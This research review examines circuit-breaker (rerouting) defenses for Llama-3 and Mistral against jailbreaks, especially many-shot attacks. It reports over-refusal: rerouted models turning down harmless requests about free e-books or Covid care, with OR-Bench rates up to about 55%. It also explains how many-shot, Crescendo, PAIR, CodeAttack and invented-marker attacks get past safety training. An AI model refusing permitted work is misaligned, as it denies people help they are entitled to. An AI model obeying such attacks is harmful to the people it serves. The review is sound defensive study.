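Hadeliya and colleagues tested AI agents with padding that could help separate the effect of length from the effect of a harmless setting. They used random text, coherent text unrelated to the task, coherent text related to it, and text from other tasks, and placed the padding either before or after the task. The same design could work on rerouted Mistral, whose context window is four times as long as Llama-3's. If random text weakened rerouting as much as related text did, length would probably be responsible. If only related text weakened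 it, the cause would more likely be the harmless setting the text gave the request.

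## Do rerouted models still learn from harmless examples?

Rerouted models probably still learn from harmless examples, but the published scores don't show how well. These models do almost as well as the originals on standard benchmarks that put worked examples in the prompt. But a model can score well on these benchmarks without learning much from the examples, so the results are only indirect evidence that benign in-context learning survives. Rerouting more clearly worsens responses to harmless requests that look dangerous, but those requests contain no examples to learn from.

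### Few-shot benchmark scores

Zou and colleagues tested knowledge and reasoning with the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked open models on six benchmarks. Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard Archive* now holds that version. The team doesn't state how many examples each prompt contained, but the leaderboard set a fixed number for each benchmark. *Non-instructional Fine-tuning* (2024) and *Team-Based Self-Play With Dual Adaptive Weighting for Fine-Tuning LLMs* (2026) list the same numbers. TruthfulQA officially had no examples, but six question-and-answer pairs preceded every question. If the team kept the standard settings, all six tests were few-shot.

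| Benchmark | Examples | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B with RR | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B with RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (57 academic subjects) | 5 | 65.6 | 65.0 | 59.1 | 58.9 |
| ARC-c (school science) | 25 | 62.0 | 61.4 | 62.3 | 62.4 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage ends) | 10 | 78.6 | 76.8 | 84.8 | 82.6 |
| TruthfulQA (common falsehoods) | 0 (in effect 6) | 51.7 | 51.7 | 66.8 | 67.0 |
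| Winogrande (commonsense reasoning) | 5 | 75.9 | 76.7 | 76.8 | 77.4 |
| GSM8K (math word problems) | 5 | 78.6 | 78.5 | 42.9 | 44.1 |
| Average | | 68.8 | 68.3 | 65.4 | 65.4 |

Rerouting lowered average benchmark scores by less than 1%, the drop Zou and colleagues describe, but HellaSwag scores fell by 1.8 points on Llama-3 and 2.2 on Mistral, the largest drop for each model.

Chance could explain most of the other changes. If p₁ and p₂ are the two models' scores as fractions and n is the number of questions, the standard error of the difference is roughly:

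√[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n ]

*On Zero-Initialized Attention* (2025) lists 1,172 questions for ARC-c, 14,042 for MMLU and 10,042 for HellaSwag. With that many questions, the standard error on ARC-c is about 2 points, so Llama-3's drop of 0.6 could easily be chance. On MMLU the standard error is about 0.6 points, the same size as Llama-3's drop. The HellaSwag drops are about three times the standard error for Llama-3 and four times for Mistral, so they are very unlikely to be chance.

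The formula treats the two scores as independent, but both models answered the same questions, so it probably overstates the error. If only 5% of Llama-3's MMLU answers had switched between right and wrong, the standard error would be about 0.2 points, and a 0.6-point drop would be unlikely to be chance. Checking this would require both models' answers to each question. *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides some other evidence of a small loss. It reports that circuit breakers lowered Llama-3's five-shot MMLU score from 62.6 to 61.2 but barely changed its score on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge.

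It isn't clear why HellaSwag suffered most, since its passages mostly describe everyday activities. The usual scoring method compares the probabilities a model assigns to four endings, so a slight shift in activations could change the top-ranked ending when the probabilities are close, without much effect on what the model would write. *What the HellaSwag?* (2025) questions whether the benchmark is a valid test of common sense. Cygnet scored 82.6 on HellaSwag, above ordinary Llama-3, so circuit breakers don't always lower the score, although Cygnet's other training may have made up for a loss.

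### Why a good few-shot score doesn't prove learning

A benchmark score combines what a model already knew with what it picked up from the prompt. To measure the second part, researchers need the gain from the examples:

gain(n) = accuracy with n examples − accuracy with none

Suppose ordinary Llama-3 would score 65.0 on MMLU with no examples, an invented but plausible figure for a model trained extensively on questions and answers. The five examples would then add 0.6 points. If rerouting had removed all of the model's ability to learn from them but left its knowledge intact, it would score 65.0, exactly what rerouted Llama-3 scored. Neither Zou and colleagues nor Yi and colleagues give MMLU scores without examples, so their results can't rule out this loss of learning.

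Adding examples to the prompt can improve a benchmark score very little, even for a model that is good at learning from prompts. In OpenAI's original GPT-3 tests, examples raised the largest model's HellaSwag score only from 78.9 to 79.3 and its ARC-c score from 51.4 to 51.5. HellaSwag, where RR did the most damage, may therefore be one of the worst benchmarks for detecting damage to in-context learning. The drop more likely reflects a change in what the model knows or how it assigns probabilities.

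Winogrande is a more promising test, because examples raised GPT-3's score on it from 70.2 to 77.7. Both rerouted models scored slightly higher on it than the originals. But GPT-3 was given more examples than the leaderboard's five, and it lacked the instruction training that might make examples less necessary.

GSM8K offers a different kind of evidence, because the standard scoring program accepts an answer only if the final number follows four hash signs, a format a model would be unlikely to guess. The examples use this format, and rerouted Llama-3 scored 78.5, so it must have followed the format most of the time. It most likely copied the format from the examples, but GSM8K's public training questions also use it, so the model may have learned it before seeing the prompt. Copying a format is also a fairly shallow kind of learning.

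Zou and colleagues also tested AI agents on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, where a model reads descriptions of software functions and has to call the right one with the right inputs. The model can't know all these details in advance, so it has to use new information from its prompt. A rerouted Llama-3 agent could still do this, scoring 76.0 compared with 74.8 for the original. However, the task requires reading a description rather than working out a rule from examples, and the retain set for that agent included harmless function calls.

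MT-Bench, which grades answers to conversational requests out of ten, is less relevant because its questions don't include worked examples. RR lowered Llama-3's score from 8.05 to 8.00 and Mistral's from 7.60 to 7.53.

### Tasks that require the examples

A better test would use tasks that a model can't do from prior knowledge, such as ordinary tasks with changed labels. Suppose a model can tell positive film reviews from negative ones 90% of the time, and it gets equal numbers of each. With flipped labels, every positive review in the examples is labeled "negative" and every negative one "positive". With arbitrary labels, positive reviews in the examples might be labeled "apple" and negative ones "river". The table shows the ideal scores, in percent, for a model that ignores the examples and for one that follows them.

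| Labels | Ignores the examples | Follows the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90 | 90 |
| Flipped | 10 | 90 |
| Arbitrary | 50 | 90 |

A model can score reliably above 50% on arbitrary labels only by learning from the examples. Its score on ordinary labels doesn't show whether it learned anything, because the score would be the same either way.

A rerouted model might fail to learn from the harmful demonstrations in many-shot jailbreaking only because they are harder to learn from. Flipped labels are a particularly useful comparison because they also require a model to go against a strong tendency, but in harmless text. If rerouting stopped a model from learning from harmful demonstrations but left it just as able to learn flipped labels, difficulty would be a much less convincing explanation.

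Researchers can avoid familiar tasks by using synthetic functions. A prompt might contain "4 → 14, 7 → 23, 10 → 32, 6 →". The rule is to multiply by three and add two, so the answer is 20. Researchers can generate as many of these rules as they like and vary the number of examples, as they can with the parity task that Ackerman and Panickssery used on another defense. They can then compare learning curves for the original and rerouted models instead of single scores. A model may still be recognizing a type of rule it saw in training, but it needs the examples to work out which rule applies.

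Neither Zou and colleagues nor Yi and colleagues report a benchmark of this kind. The retain loss gives some reason to expect good results, but a list of number pairs or mislabeled reviews looks quite different from the conversations in the retain set. The experiment would take little compute, because the rerouted models are public and the prompts are short.

### Harmless requests that look harmful

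RR's effect on harmless use depends heavily on how close a request is to harmful text. Zou and colleagues measured over-refusal on 500 requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, so most of the requests are far from harmful text. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) instead contains automatically generated harmless prompts that models are likely to refuse.

Ben Thompson, who wrote *Breaking Circuit Breakers* with Michael Sklar, tested rerouted Llama-3 on both sets and posted the results in the comments as tbenthompson. Nafis repeated the OR-Bench test on both rerouted models in *Accumulating attacks against circuit breaker*. The figures that Nafis labels as refusal rates are almost certainly the shares of prompts that the models answered. Otherwise, ordinary Mistral would have refused 99.4% of harmless prompts, and the text treats the lower figures for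 rerouted models as a loss of usefulness. The table therefore subtracts the figures from 100 to give refusal rates.

| Requests | Study | Sample | Model | Original, refused (%) | Rerouted, refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | Zou and colleagues | 500 | Llama-3-8B | 2.2 | 6.2 |
| WildChat | Zou and colleagues | 500 | Mistral-7B | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| WildChat | Thompson | 200 | Llama-3-8B | 5.5 | 9.0 |
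| OR-Bench | Thompson | – | Llama-3-8B | 4.0 | 38.5 |
| OR-Bench | Nafis | 500 | Llama-3-8B | 3.2 | 46.4 |
| OR-Bench | Nafis | 500 | Mistral-7B | 0.6 | 55.2 |
| OR-Bench | Yi and colleagues | 130 | Llama-3-8B | 10.0 | 13.3 |

The increase that Zou and colleagues found on WildChat amounts to 20 more refusals in 500 requests for Llama-3, which is probably more than chance. For Mistral, it is only seven more refusals, which could easily be chance.

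On OR-Bench, two of the three Llama-3 results show a large increase in refusals, while the third, from Yi and colleagues, shows almost none. With 130 prompts, their difference of 3.3 points has a standard error of about 4 points, so they can't distinguish a small increase from no increase. Sampling error doesn't explain the gap between their 13.3% and the other two figures, but the way they counted refusals might. Their judge model sorted responses into direct refusals, indirect refusals and direct answers, with no category for gibberish, so it may have counted some garbled responses, like those Wertheizer and colleagues found on the same benchmark, as answers. Yi and colleagues also give two different over-refusal rates for their own defense on the same model, 26.2% and 36.2%, so their figures need some caution.

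Zou and colleagues point out that Claude 3 Opus refused 20.6% of the same WildChat requests, far more than either rerouted model. Thompson got similar numbers but, after reading the responses, concluded that refusals on WildChat mostly had little to do with detecting harm. For example, Claude models declined to write about copyrighted characters, or asked for clarification, which the judge counted as a refusal. On OR-Bench, Claude 3 Opus refused 9% of prompts, far fewer than rerouted Llama-3.

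Rerouting seemed to add the same kind of refusals on both sets. When asked for free e-book websites, ordinary Llama-3 discussed Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books, while the rerouted model refused. Thompson could also provoke refusals by mentioning crime in an innocent message. When told that a neighbor was a drug dealer who liked guns and explosives, ordinary Llama-3 was sympathetic, but the rerouted model said it couldn't provide information on illegal activities. It also refused to help someone with Covid get treatment "without breaking the law". Thompson suspected that rerouting had made the model react more to particular words and less to the request as a whole, though the model also recognized a euphemism for murder.

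Another commenter on *Breaking Circuit Breakers* doubted that this matters much, because many OR-Bench prompts are strange. One asks for help installing Python without unauthorized access or illicit activities, and few real users would mind if a model refused it. Thompson replied that a more cautious model will refuse more attacks as well as more harmless requests, so RR's security improvement looks smaller once the extra refusals are taken into account.

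Zou and colleagues partly controlled for this when they compared RR with probes. They set the probes to flag about as many WildChat requests as RR refused, and RR still stopped more attacks. But WildChat contains few borderline requests, so two defenses could block similar numbers of requests there and differ widely on OR-Bench. It would be fairer to adjust the probes until they blocked as many OR-Bench prompts as RR does, then rerun the attacks.

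The over-refusal prompts contain no demonstrations, so a rerouted model can't be failing on them because it has lost a way of learning from demonstrations. An overly broad content check would produce the same failures. It could also make the model fail at a harmless few-shot task whose examples mention drugs or weapons, even if its ability to learn were intact.

### Harmless tasks with harmful text

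The obvious practical case is content moderation, in which a model learns from labeled examples to identify abusive comments. None of the leaderboard's six benchmarks tests this, and neither does WildChat or OR-Bench.

A rerouted model might refuse such a task, as it did when a user mentioned a drug-dealing neighbor. Or it might try to answer but do badly, because rerouting also affects harmful text that the model reads but doesn't write. The outcome might also depend on how fine the distinctions are. If rerouting gives abusive text unusual activations, the model could still learn to use them as a sign of toxicity, so it might still be able to label comments "toxic" or "not toxic". Telling a threat from an insult would be harder if rerouting had scrambled the details of both.

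MMLU could provide a rough first check. Its 57 subjects include computer security and virology, which are closer than most to the topics in the circuit breaker set. If rerouting lowers accuracy more in those subjects than in others, that would suggest it interferes with harmless questions on sensitive topics, though the model might have lost knowledge rather than the ability to learn from examples.

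A more careful experiment would keep the task the same and change only the text. The model could learn to sort comments into sports and politics, using arbitrary labels such as "A" and "B". One version would use abusive comments and the other polite ones. Researchers would measure the gain from examples in each version, for both the original and the rerouted model. If rerouting reduced the gain only for the abusive comments, the cause would have to be the text, because the rule is harmless and identical in both versions.

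## What do internal measurements show about why rerouting holds or fails?

Activation measurements suggest that rerouting holds when a model represents text as harmful and fails when earlier text makes the same content look harmless. Nobody seems to have measured a rerouted model's activations as harmful demonstrations accumulate, so these measurements show much less about in-context learning. The closest evidence comes from models without rerouting, in which demonstrations gradually move a harmful request's activations toward those of harmless requests.

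### Where rerouting changes the activations

Zou and colleagues compared the activations of original and rerouted models token by token, at layers 5, 10 and 20. On the opening of a drug recipe, the two models' activations were much the same at layer 5, but their cosine similarity fell sharply from layer 10 onward. Training could have altered the earliest layers too, because RR's adapters start at layer 0, but the large changes appeared only from the first layer where the team applied the rerouting loss.

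The activation vectors also often became much longer, although the rerouting loss does not depend on length. With an opening about making a bomb, they became clearly longer at layer 20 but not much longer at layer 10. When the team disguised the drug's name, Mistral's cosine similarities fell only slightly, and the clearest sign of rerouting was longer activations in the later layers once the model began to write.

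The growth may occur because each layer in these models adds its output to the vector it receives. Suppose an activation has length 1 and the adapters add a vector of length 10 at right angles to it. The result has a length of about 10.05, and its cosine with the original is about 0.1. The original activation is still there in full, as a small part of a much larger one. Later layers rescale their input before using it, so they would receive the original information at about a tenth of its usual strength. Zou and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but if it is right, RR leaves harmful information in the activation and only makes it weaker relative to the rest.

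A cosine of zero between an activation before and after RR shows that its direction has changed, but not how much information it still carries. If RR applied the same 90-degree rotation to every harmful activation, the distances between them would stay the same, and a newly trained classifier could still distinguish requests about bombs from requests about poisons. The last third of the model keeps its original weights, so it probably couldn't interpret the rotated activations, which would explain why the model outputs gibberish.

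The measurement also doesn't cover learning from demonstrations, which requires a model to carry information from earlier answers to a later request. Zou and colleagues compared two models on the same short passage, with no examples before it. The cosines on that passage might look the same whether RR preserved, damaged or removed the learning process.

### Comparing rerouting with a monitor

Zou and colleagues built harmfulness probes that stop an answer when they detect harmful text. The probes leave the model unchanged, so they help show how much of RR's success requires changing it. They read the activations of each token in an answer, at layer 16 in Mistral and the final layer in Llama-3. One probe was linear, meaning it computed a weighted sum of the activation's numbers, and the other was a small neural network.

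The team set the probes' sensitivity so that they blocked about as many harmless WildChat requests as RR did, 6.2% on Llama-3 and about 3.5% on Mistral. The table gives the attack success rates in percent. Without either defense, the rates averaged 32.6% on Llama-3 and 80.6% on Mistral.

| Test | Llama-3, linear probe | Llama-3, network probe | Llama-3, RR | Mistral, linear probe | Mistral, network probe | Mistral, RR |
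|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 6.6 | 5.8 | 1.2 | 16.6 | 12.5 | 4.9 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 7.4 | 5.2 | 6.8 |
| TAP-T | 8.3 | 6.2 | 2.1 | 27.5 | 26.2 | 17.5 |
| GCG | 11.6 | 9.1 | 2.5 | 18.0 | 14.6 | 11.2 |
| Input embedding | 16.8 | 12.2 | 9.6 | 16.3 | 13.0 | 15.7 |
| Average | 9.0 | 6.8 | 3.1 | 19.0 | 14.3 | 11.2 |

The network probe achieved 87% of RR's reduction on Llama-3 and 96% on Mistral, where it beat RR on two of the five tests. Even the linear probe achieved at least 80% on both models.

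A probe provides most of RR's benefit on these tests without changing the model, so that much of the benefit doesn't require changing how the model learns. RR's success is therefore at least as consistent with a content check as with separate mechanisms for harmful and benign learning. This doesn't prove that RR works like a monitor, since two defenses can stop the same attacks for different reasons.

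Zou and colleagues warn that the test was easier for the probes because the attacker didn't know about them. GCG and the embedding attack search for an input that works on the target model, so they were optimized against rerouting but not against the probe. The prompts in the other three tests don't adapt to the target, which makes the comparison fairer. On those three tests, the network probe achieved 73% of RR's reduction on Llama-3 and 92% on Mistral. The argument still holds, though it is weaker for Llama-3.

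### How demonstrations move a request's activations

None of those tests used demonstrations. Chen and colleagues measured the drift toward benign activations in ordinary versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They first recorded activations for harmful and harmless requests on their own and plotted them along the two directions in which they varied most, which gave a harmful region and a benign one. They then placed a fixed harmful request after 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 harmful demonstrations and plotted the activation of the prompt's final token. By 16 demonstrations, it lay entirely on the benign side.

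The cause of the movement is less certain, because a prompt with 16 demonstrations is much longer than the isolated requests used to build the map and repeats a question-and-answer pattern. Placing the same request after 16 harmless pairs of equal length would show how much the harmful content matters. That control is important because Kim and colleagues found that harmless pairs could weaken Llama models' safety about as much as harmful ones.

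### Demonstrations as temporary fine-tuning

Chen and colleagues explain the drift as implicit fine-tuning, meaning that putting harmful demonstrations in the prompt has much the same effect as briefly training the model on them. They build on *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025), which shows that adding context to a prompt is mathematically equivalent to leaving that context out and changing some of the model's weights.

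Suppose a layer has a single weight of 4. The attention step, which gathers information from other tokens, passes the layer a 2 when the prompt contains only the request, so the layer outputs 8. If added context changes that 2 to a 3, the output is 12. A weight of 6 would have produced the same output without the context, so the context has the same effect as raising the weight from 4 to 6.

For vectors, let W be the weights, a the result of attention without the context, and d the difference the context makes. The equivalent change in the weights is:

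ΔW = (W d) aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Multiplying ΔW by a gives W d, which is exactly what the context added to the output. This equality holds for any context, including meaningless filler, so it doesn't by itself show that a model has learned anything. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the result but leaves the analysis of these weight changes in models trained on language to future work.

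Chen and colleagues go further and treat the change as a step of gradient descent on the demonstrations. In their account, the activation Z of a request x shifts by:

ΔZ(x) ≈ −(η/N) Σ ∇Z(x) ∇L(i)

Here the sum runs over all N demonstrations, η is the step size, and L(i) is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to the answer in demonstration i. ∇L(i) and ∇Z(x) describe how small changes in the weights affect L(i) and the request's activation, respectively. The formula is a first-order approximation that treats these effects as constant during the step, so it is accurate only when the step is small.

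In a model with one weight, raising the weight might lower L at a rate of 3 and raise Z at a rate of 2. If η is 0.1, a gradient step on L raises the weight by 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, which raises Z by 0.3 × 2 = 0.6.

With 16 identical demonstrations, the formula still gives 0.6, because it averages over them. Yet the measured drift grew as Chen and colleagues added demonstrations. The formula could match that growth only if the step size grew with N, or if the formula added the demonstrations' effects, as the paper's formula for ordinary fine-tuning does. Adding them would give 9.6 here, a much larger step for which the approximation might no longer hold.

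A more basic gap is that the derivation assumes, without showing, that reading demonstrations acts like a gradient step. It defines the activation after the demonstrations as the activation after such a step, so the algebra shows only where a step would move the request's activation. A direct check would be to fine-tune a model on the same 16 demonstrations and see whether the request's activation moves in the same direction as when the model reads them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation doesn't capture every detail of the architecture or of a model's safety training.

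If the account is roughly right, it favors a single learning process for both harmful and benign examples, because the formula has no term for harm. The same calculation would apply if the harmful answers were replaced with French translations, although the activation would move in a different direction.

A shared procedure could still rely on separable parts. The formula covers all the model's weights, but harmful answers might depend mainly on one group of weights and translations on another. A defense might then disable one kind of learning without the other.

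### A refusal after the request

Chen and colleagues used their account to design a defense called SafeEnd. After the user's request, it adds one fixed example in which someone asks how to bypass security checks and the assistant refuses. In theory, harmful demonstrations cause a slow, diffuse drift, while a single refusal produces a large, concentrated update toward safety that can cancel the drift.

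The table gives attack success rates (%) on Llama-3.1-8B for different positions of the example, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge.

| Position of the refusal | Many-shot, HarmBench | Many-shot, AdvBench | Crescendo, HarmBench | Crescendo, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added example | 63.5 | 74.8 | 77.0 | 86.2 |
| Start of the prompt | 58.0 | 69.0 | 71.5 | 80.3 |
| Among the demonstrations | 42.5 | 51.2 | 55.8 | 63.0 |
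| After the request | 4.2 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

SafeEnd also reduced the success of many-shot attacks on HarmBench requests from 39.5% to 3.5% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 10.2% to 4.5% on GPT-4o. It had little effect on ordinary use. Llama-3.1's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell from 44.3 to 44.0, and its refusal rate on XSTest's harmless requests rose from 9.0% to 9.2%. The number of demonstrations in the main tests is unclear. The paper labels these results as 32-shot, but elsewhere it gives the same 63.5% for Llama at 64 shots and reports that Qwen reaches 39.5% only as the number of shots rises toward 256.

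The defense works well, but its success is weak evidence for the theory behind it. The formula does not include order, so a refusal at the start should help as much as one at the end. By the formula, ten safety examples should also outweigh one, yet a rival defense that inserted ten lowered Llama's rate only from 63.5% to 55.0%. SafeEnd also did best against Crescendo, which doesn't rely on a list of harmful demonstrations.

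In these models, later text can't change the activations of earlier tokens, so an example placed after the request can't pull the request's activations back toward the harmful region in the way the theory describes. It can affect only what follows, including the answer. A simpler explanation is that a refusal just before the answer makes another refusal likely. The warnings that Anil and colleagues placed around a many-shot prompt may have worked for a similar reason.

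### Does the harm disappear, or only the refusal?

A request's activation might drift because the model no longer represents the request as harmful, or because it is no longer preparing to refuse. *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that models represent harmfulness and refusal differently. Activations at the last token of a request grouped by whether the request was harmful, even when the model wrongly accepted or refused it. Activations at the last token of the formatting that follows the request grouped by whether the model would refuse.

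The team computed one direction for harmfulness and one for refusal, each from the difference between the groups. In Llama 2, the cosine between the two directions was only about 0.1. To check that the directions had different effects, the researchers told a model that a user wanted to make a cake and asked whether this could cause harm. They instructed the model to answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" otherwise. Adding the harmfulness direction to the activations changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". This is stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy because the researchers changed the activations and observed the effect.

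*LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* also reports that harmfulness directions vary across risk categories, while refusal directions are more consistent. If RR relies on representations of harmfulness, that variation could explain why its protection on Llama-3 depended so much on the topics in its training text.

The distinction affects how to interpret the drift that Chen and colleagues measured at the final token of the prompt. If their prompts included the usual formatting after the request, that token is where Zhao and colleagues found refusal, and the move to the "benign" side may mean only that the model was about to comply. Zhao and colleagues also found that a model's representation of harmfulness largely survives malicious fine-tuning. If demonstrations act like such fine-tuning, they too should weaken refusal more than the representation of harm.

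*JailbreakScope* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) seems to disagree. He and colleagues trained probes on the last token of each prompt and found that jailbreaks made harmful requests look safe, in some cases through every layer of Llama-2-7B. However, when they converted the probes' directions into words, two of the three kinds of probe gave words such as "Sure" and "Sorry". The probes may therefore have detected agreement and refusal more than harm. They also caution that accurate probes don't show that a model uses the same information to decide how to respond.

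Husieva and Alvarez separated harmfulness from refusal in multi-turn conversations. They attacked three ordinary models with Crescendo, ActorAttack and X-Teaming, in which several AI agents plan the attack together. Their harmfulness direction worked better in later turns, but it had only a low cosine similarity with the direction that distinguished successful attacks from failed ones, which they used as a stand-in for refusal. They conclude that multi-turn attacks don't work by hiding harm from the model.

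The evidence is correlational, and later messages may simply be more explicit. But each attack produced a somewhat different harmfulness direction, and directions computed from single requests were less reliable in long conversations. An ordinary model may therefore represent a conversation as harmful in a way that RR, which was trained on short samples, never learned to reroute.

These measurements all concern the prompt, but RR can also act on the answer. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined answers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B after three kinds of successful attack. PAIR's rewritten requests suppressed the harmfulness direction in the prompt, but it became strongly active again as the model wrote its harmful answer. The direction was also active in answers to a role-playing attack. With CodeAttack, which hides a request in a programming task, the signal stayed much weaker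 throughout. *HARC* measured each type of answer at the token where its signal peaked, which may make the recovery look stronger than it is across a whole answer.

Their tests of circuit breakers partly fit this pattern. On Llama-3.1-8B, circuit breakers cut PAIR's success rate from 47.0% to 11.7%, but CodeAttack's only from 35.0% to 27.7%. On Qwen2.5-7B, circuit breakers did little against any of the four attacks tested, lowering the average success rate from 63.2% to 50.9%. A weak harmfulness signal therefore can't be the only reason rerouting fails.

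### What drift would do to a rerouted model

Rerouting can act while the model reads the demonstrations in a many-shot prompt, while it reads the final request, and while it writes an answer. Drift could affect each stage differently.

The first harmful demonstration has little text before it, so drift can't yet have disguised it. It also closely resembles RR's training text, and Zou and colleagues saw rerouting begin while a model was still reading a supplied answer. The rest of the prompt might then draw on disrupted activations from layer 10 onward, and the drift seen in ordinary models might never develop. In that case, the attack would fail because the model couldn't process the demonstrations properly. Earlier layers might still pass information between demonstrations normally, so the disruption might be incomplete.

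The two public rerouted models could behave differently at the final request. Llama-3's circuit breaker set contained only harmful answers, so its rerouting may respond mainly to those. Mistral had no strong refusals to work around, and its rerouting may also respond to requests. If so, drift could remove some protection from Mistral that Llama-3 barely had.

The answer is probably the most important stage. If demonstrations weaken only refusal, the model will start a harmful answer with activations that still trigger rerouting, which should turn the answer into gibberish. But if drift also makes the answer look harmless, rerouting should weaken as the number of demonstrations grows. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* found a similar effect with Crescendo, whose conversation history made harmful answers look mostly benign to probes.

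Researchers could distinguish these outcomes by giving the original and rerouted models the same demonstrations, the same request and the same opening of a harmful answer, then comparing activations at each stage.

| Demonstrations in the rerouted model | Request and answer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupted from the start | Disrupted too | Rerouting interferes with reading, so the test reveals little about learning |
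| Mostly normal | Request drifts as in the original, but the answer is disrupted | The model learns to comply, and a content check stops the answer |
| Mostly normal | Request drifts, and the answer also looks normal | Demonstrations keep rerouting from triggering |
| Mostly normal | Request doesn't drift | The model may have lost the ability to learn from these demonstrations |

The last result would be the best evidence for separate mechanisms if harmless demonstrations still moved the activations of harmless requests as they did in the original model. The experiment wouldn't need especially long prompts, because sixteen demonstrations were enough to move the request's activations across the map in Llama-3.1, and that many would usually fit in rerouted Llama-3's context window.

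## Do other training defenses show the same pattern?

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) showed that ordinary fine-tuning, which supervises only what a model writes, can stop it from following harmful demonstrations and still leave it able to learn from harmless ones. Producing this pattern therefore doesn't require training on activations, even if a rerouted model also shows it. Several newer defenses also act on activations, and some beat RR on single-prompt attacks, but researchers have done little to test them on demonstrations.

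### Fine-tuning on many-shot attacks

Ackerman and Panickssery fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 4,000 examples, including many-shot attacks. In each attack, an assistant insulted users 8 to 65 times or answered harmful questions 8 to 49 times, then refused or answered politely when asked one more question. The training loss on these attacks covered only that last response, so it did not directly constrain the model's activations. The other examples were ordinary conversations and a few number-sequence puzzles.

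Half of the attacks used the model's real markers for user and assistant turns. The other half used invented markers, which an attacker would need if a service stripped the real ones from users' messages.

The researchers then measured the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of bad answers after 0 to 48 shots. Two of the four test sets came from the same sources as the training attacks, and two were new collections of harmful questions and answers. The table gives the slopes on a log-log plot, which appear to be measured per doubling of the number of shots. A negative slope means more demonstrations make the bad answer more likely.

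| Test set | Source used in training | Original, invented markers | Fine-tuned, invented markers | Fine-tuned, real markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers 1 | Yes | −0.022 | −0.013 | −0.011 |
| Harmful answers 2 | No | −0.003 | 0.003 | 0.010 |
| Harmful answers 3 | No | −0.007 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Insults | Yes | −0.013 | 0.005 | 0.001 |

The original model's slope on insults was also −0.013 with real markers. On the other three sets, its slope was significantly steeper with real markers than with invented ones. Fine-tuning eliminated the downward slope on three of the four sets. On the first set, it made the slope shallower, by about two-fifths with invented markers and by more than half with real ones.

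The model's behavior changed more. The next table gives the percentage of answers that Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged inappropriate when the attack used real markers. The maximum was 28 shots for the third set and 48 for the others.

| Test set | Original, 0 shots | Original, 4 shots | Original, maximum | Fine-tuned, 0 shots | Fine-tuned, 4 shots | Fine-tuned, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers 1 | 5 | 4 | 44 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
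| Harmful answers 2 | 1 | 6 | 29 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Harmful answers 3 | 1 | 3 | 21 | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Insults | 2 | 42 | 96 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

A model's behavior can evidently change a lot even when the slope is small. On insults, the original model's slope was only −0.013, yet its rate of inappropriate answers rose from 2% to 96%. This is probably because the NLL averages over every token of an answer, while the first few tokens largely determine whether the model complies.

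The positive slopes are better evidence about the mechanism. A model that had lost the ability to learn from harmful demonstrations would have a slope of zero. On the second set, more demonstrations made the harmful answer less likely, so the fine-tuned model was still responding to them, but in the opposite direction. It may have learned to treat a run of bad answers as a warning. Such a content check would grow stronger as the attack got longer, and the model would need to recognize the pattern in the demonstrations to apply it.

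The first set is the exception, because its slope stayed negative even though the model had trained on attacks from the same source. Ackerman and Panickssery project that this attack would start to work at around 256 shots, about four times as many as fit within their 8,192-token limit. This projection is rough because they estimated the NLL at which jailbreaks begin by interpolating between two results.

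### What the fine-tuned model could still do

On the parity task, the fine-tuned model did essentially as well as the original with 1 to 64 examples. This is better evidence that benign in-context learning survives than anything published on RR, because a model can't do the task without the examples. But the number-sequence puzzles in the training data may have helped. Testing the model on a task less like the puzzles, such as classifying reviews with flipped labels, would show how broadly in-context learning was preserved.

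Fine-tuning didn't make the model more cautious in general. Compared with the original, it refused significantly fewer of 200 harmless OR-Bench prompts that look dangerous and at least as many of 200 toxic ones. RR, by contrast, sharply raised refusals of harmless OR-Bench prompts in two of three tests on Llama-3. The fine-tuned model scored 7.73 on MT-Bench, which measures conversation, and the original scored 7.85, a difference well within chance.

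The fine-tuned model did somewhat worse in long, harmless conversations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared the two models' replies after a series of friendly exchanges and preferred the original's 52% of the time and the fine-tuned model's 23%. Ackerman and Panickssery attribute this to style, because the fine-tuned model explained less and used fewer lists. Neither model's replies were inappropriate.

### Why earlier fine-tuning moved only the intercept

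The flatter slopes contrast with the 2024 result of Anil and colleagues, whose fine-tuning changed only the intercept. *Role embeddings: Making authorship more salient to LLMs*, an earlier post with similarly designed training data, also treated the slope as something standard fine-tuning had failed to reduce.

Ackerman and Panickssery credit the invented markers for their different result. They report that a model fine-tuned without examples containing these markers did not generalize beyond its training set. Varied markers might force a model to recognize an attack by its content instead of its formatting.

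The number of shots in training could matter as much. Anil and colleagues trained on attacks with up to ten shots and tested with up to 30, while Ackerman and Panickssery trained on attacks as long as the longest in their tests. Ackerman and Panickssery's flat slopes therefore show that fine-tuning can work across the range it covers, but not that it works beyond that range. Training with invented markers on at most ten shots and testing at 48 would distinguish between the two explanations.

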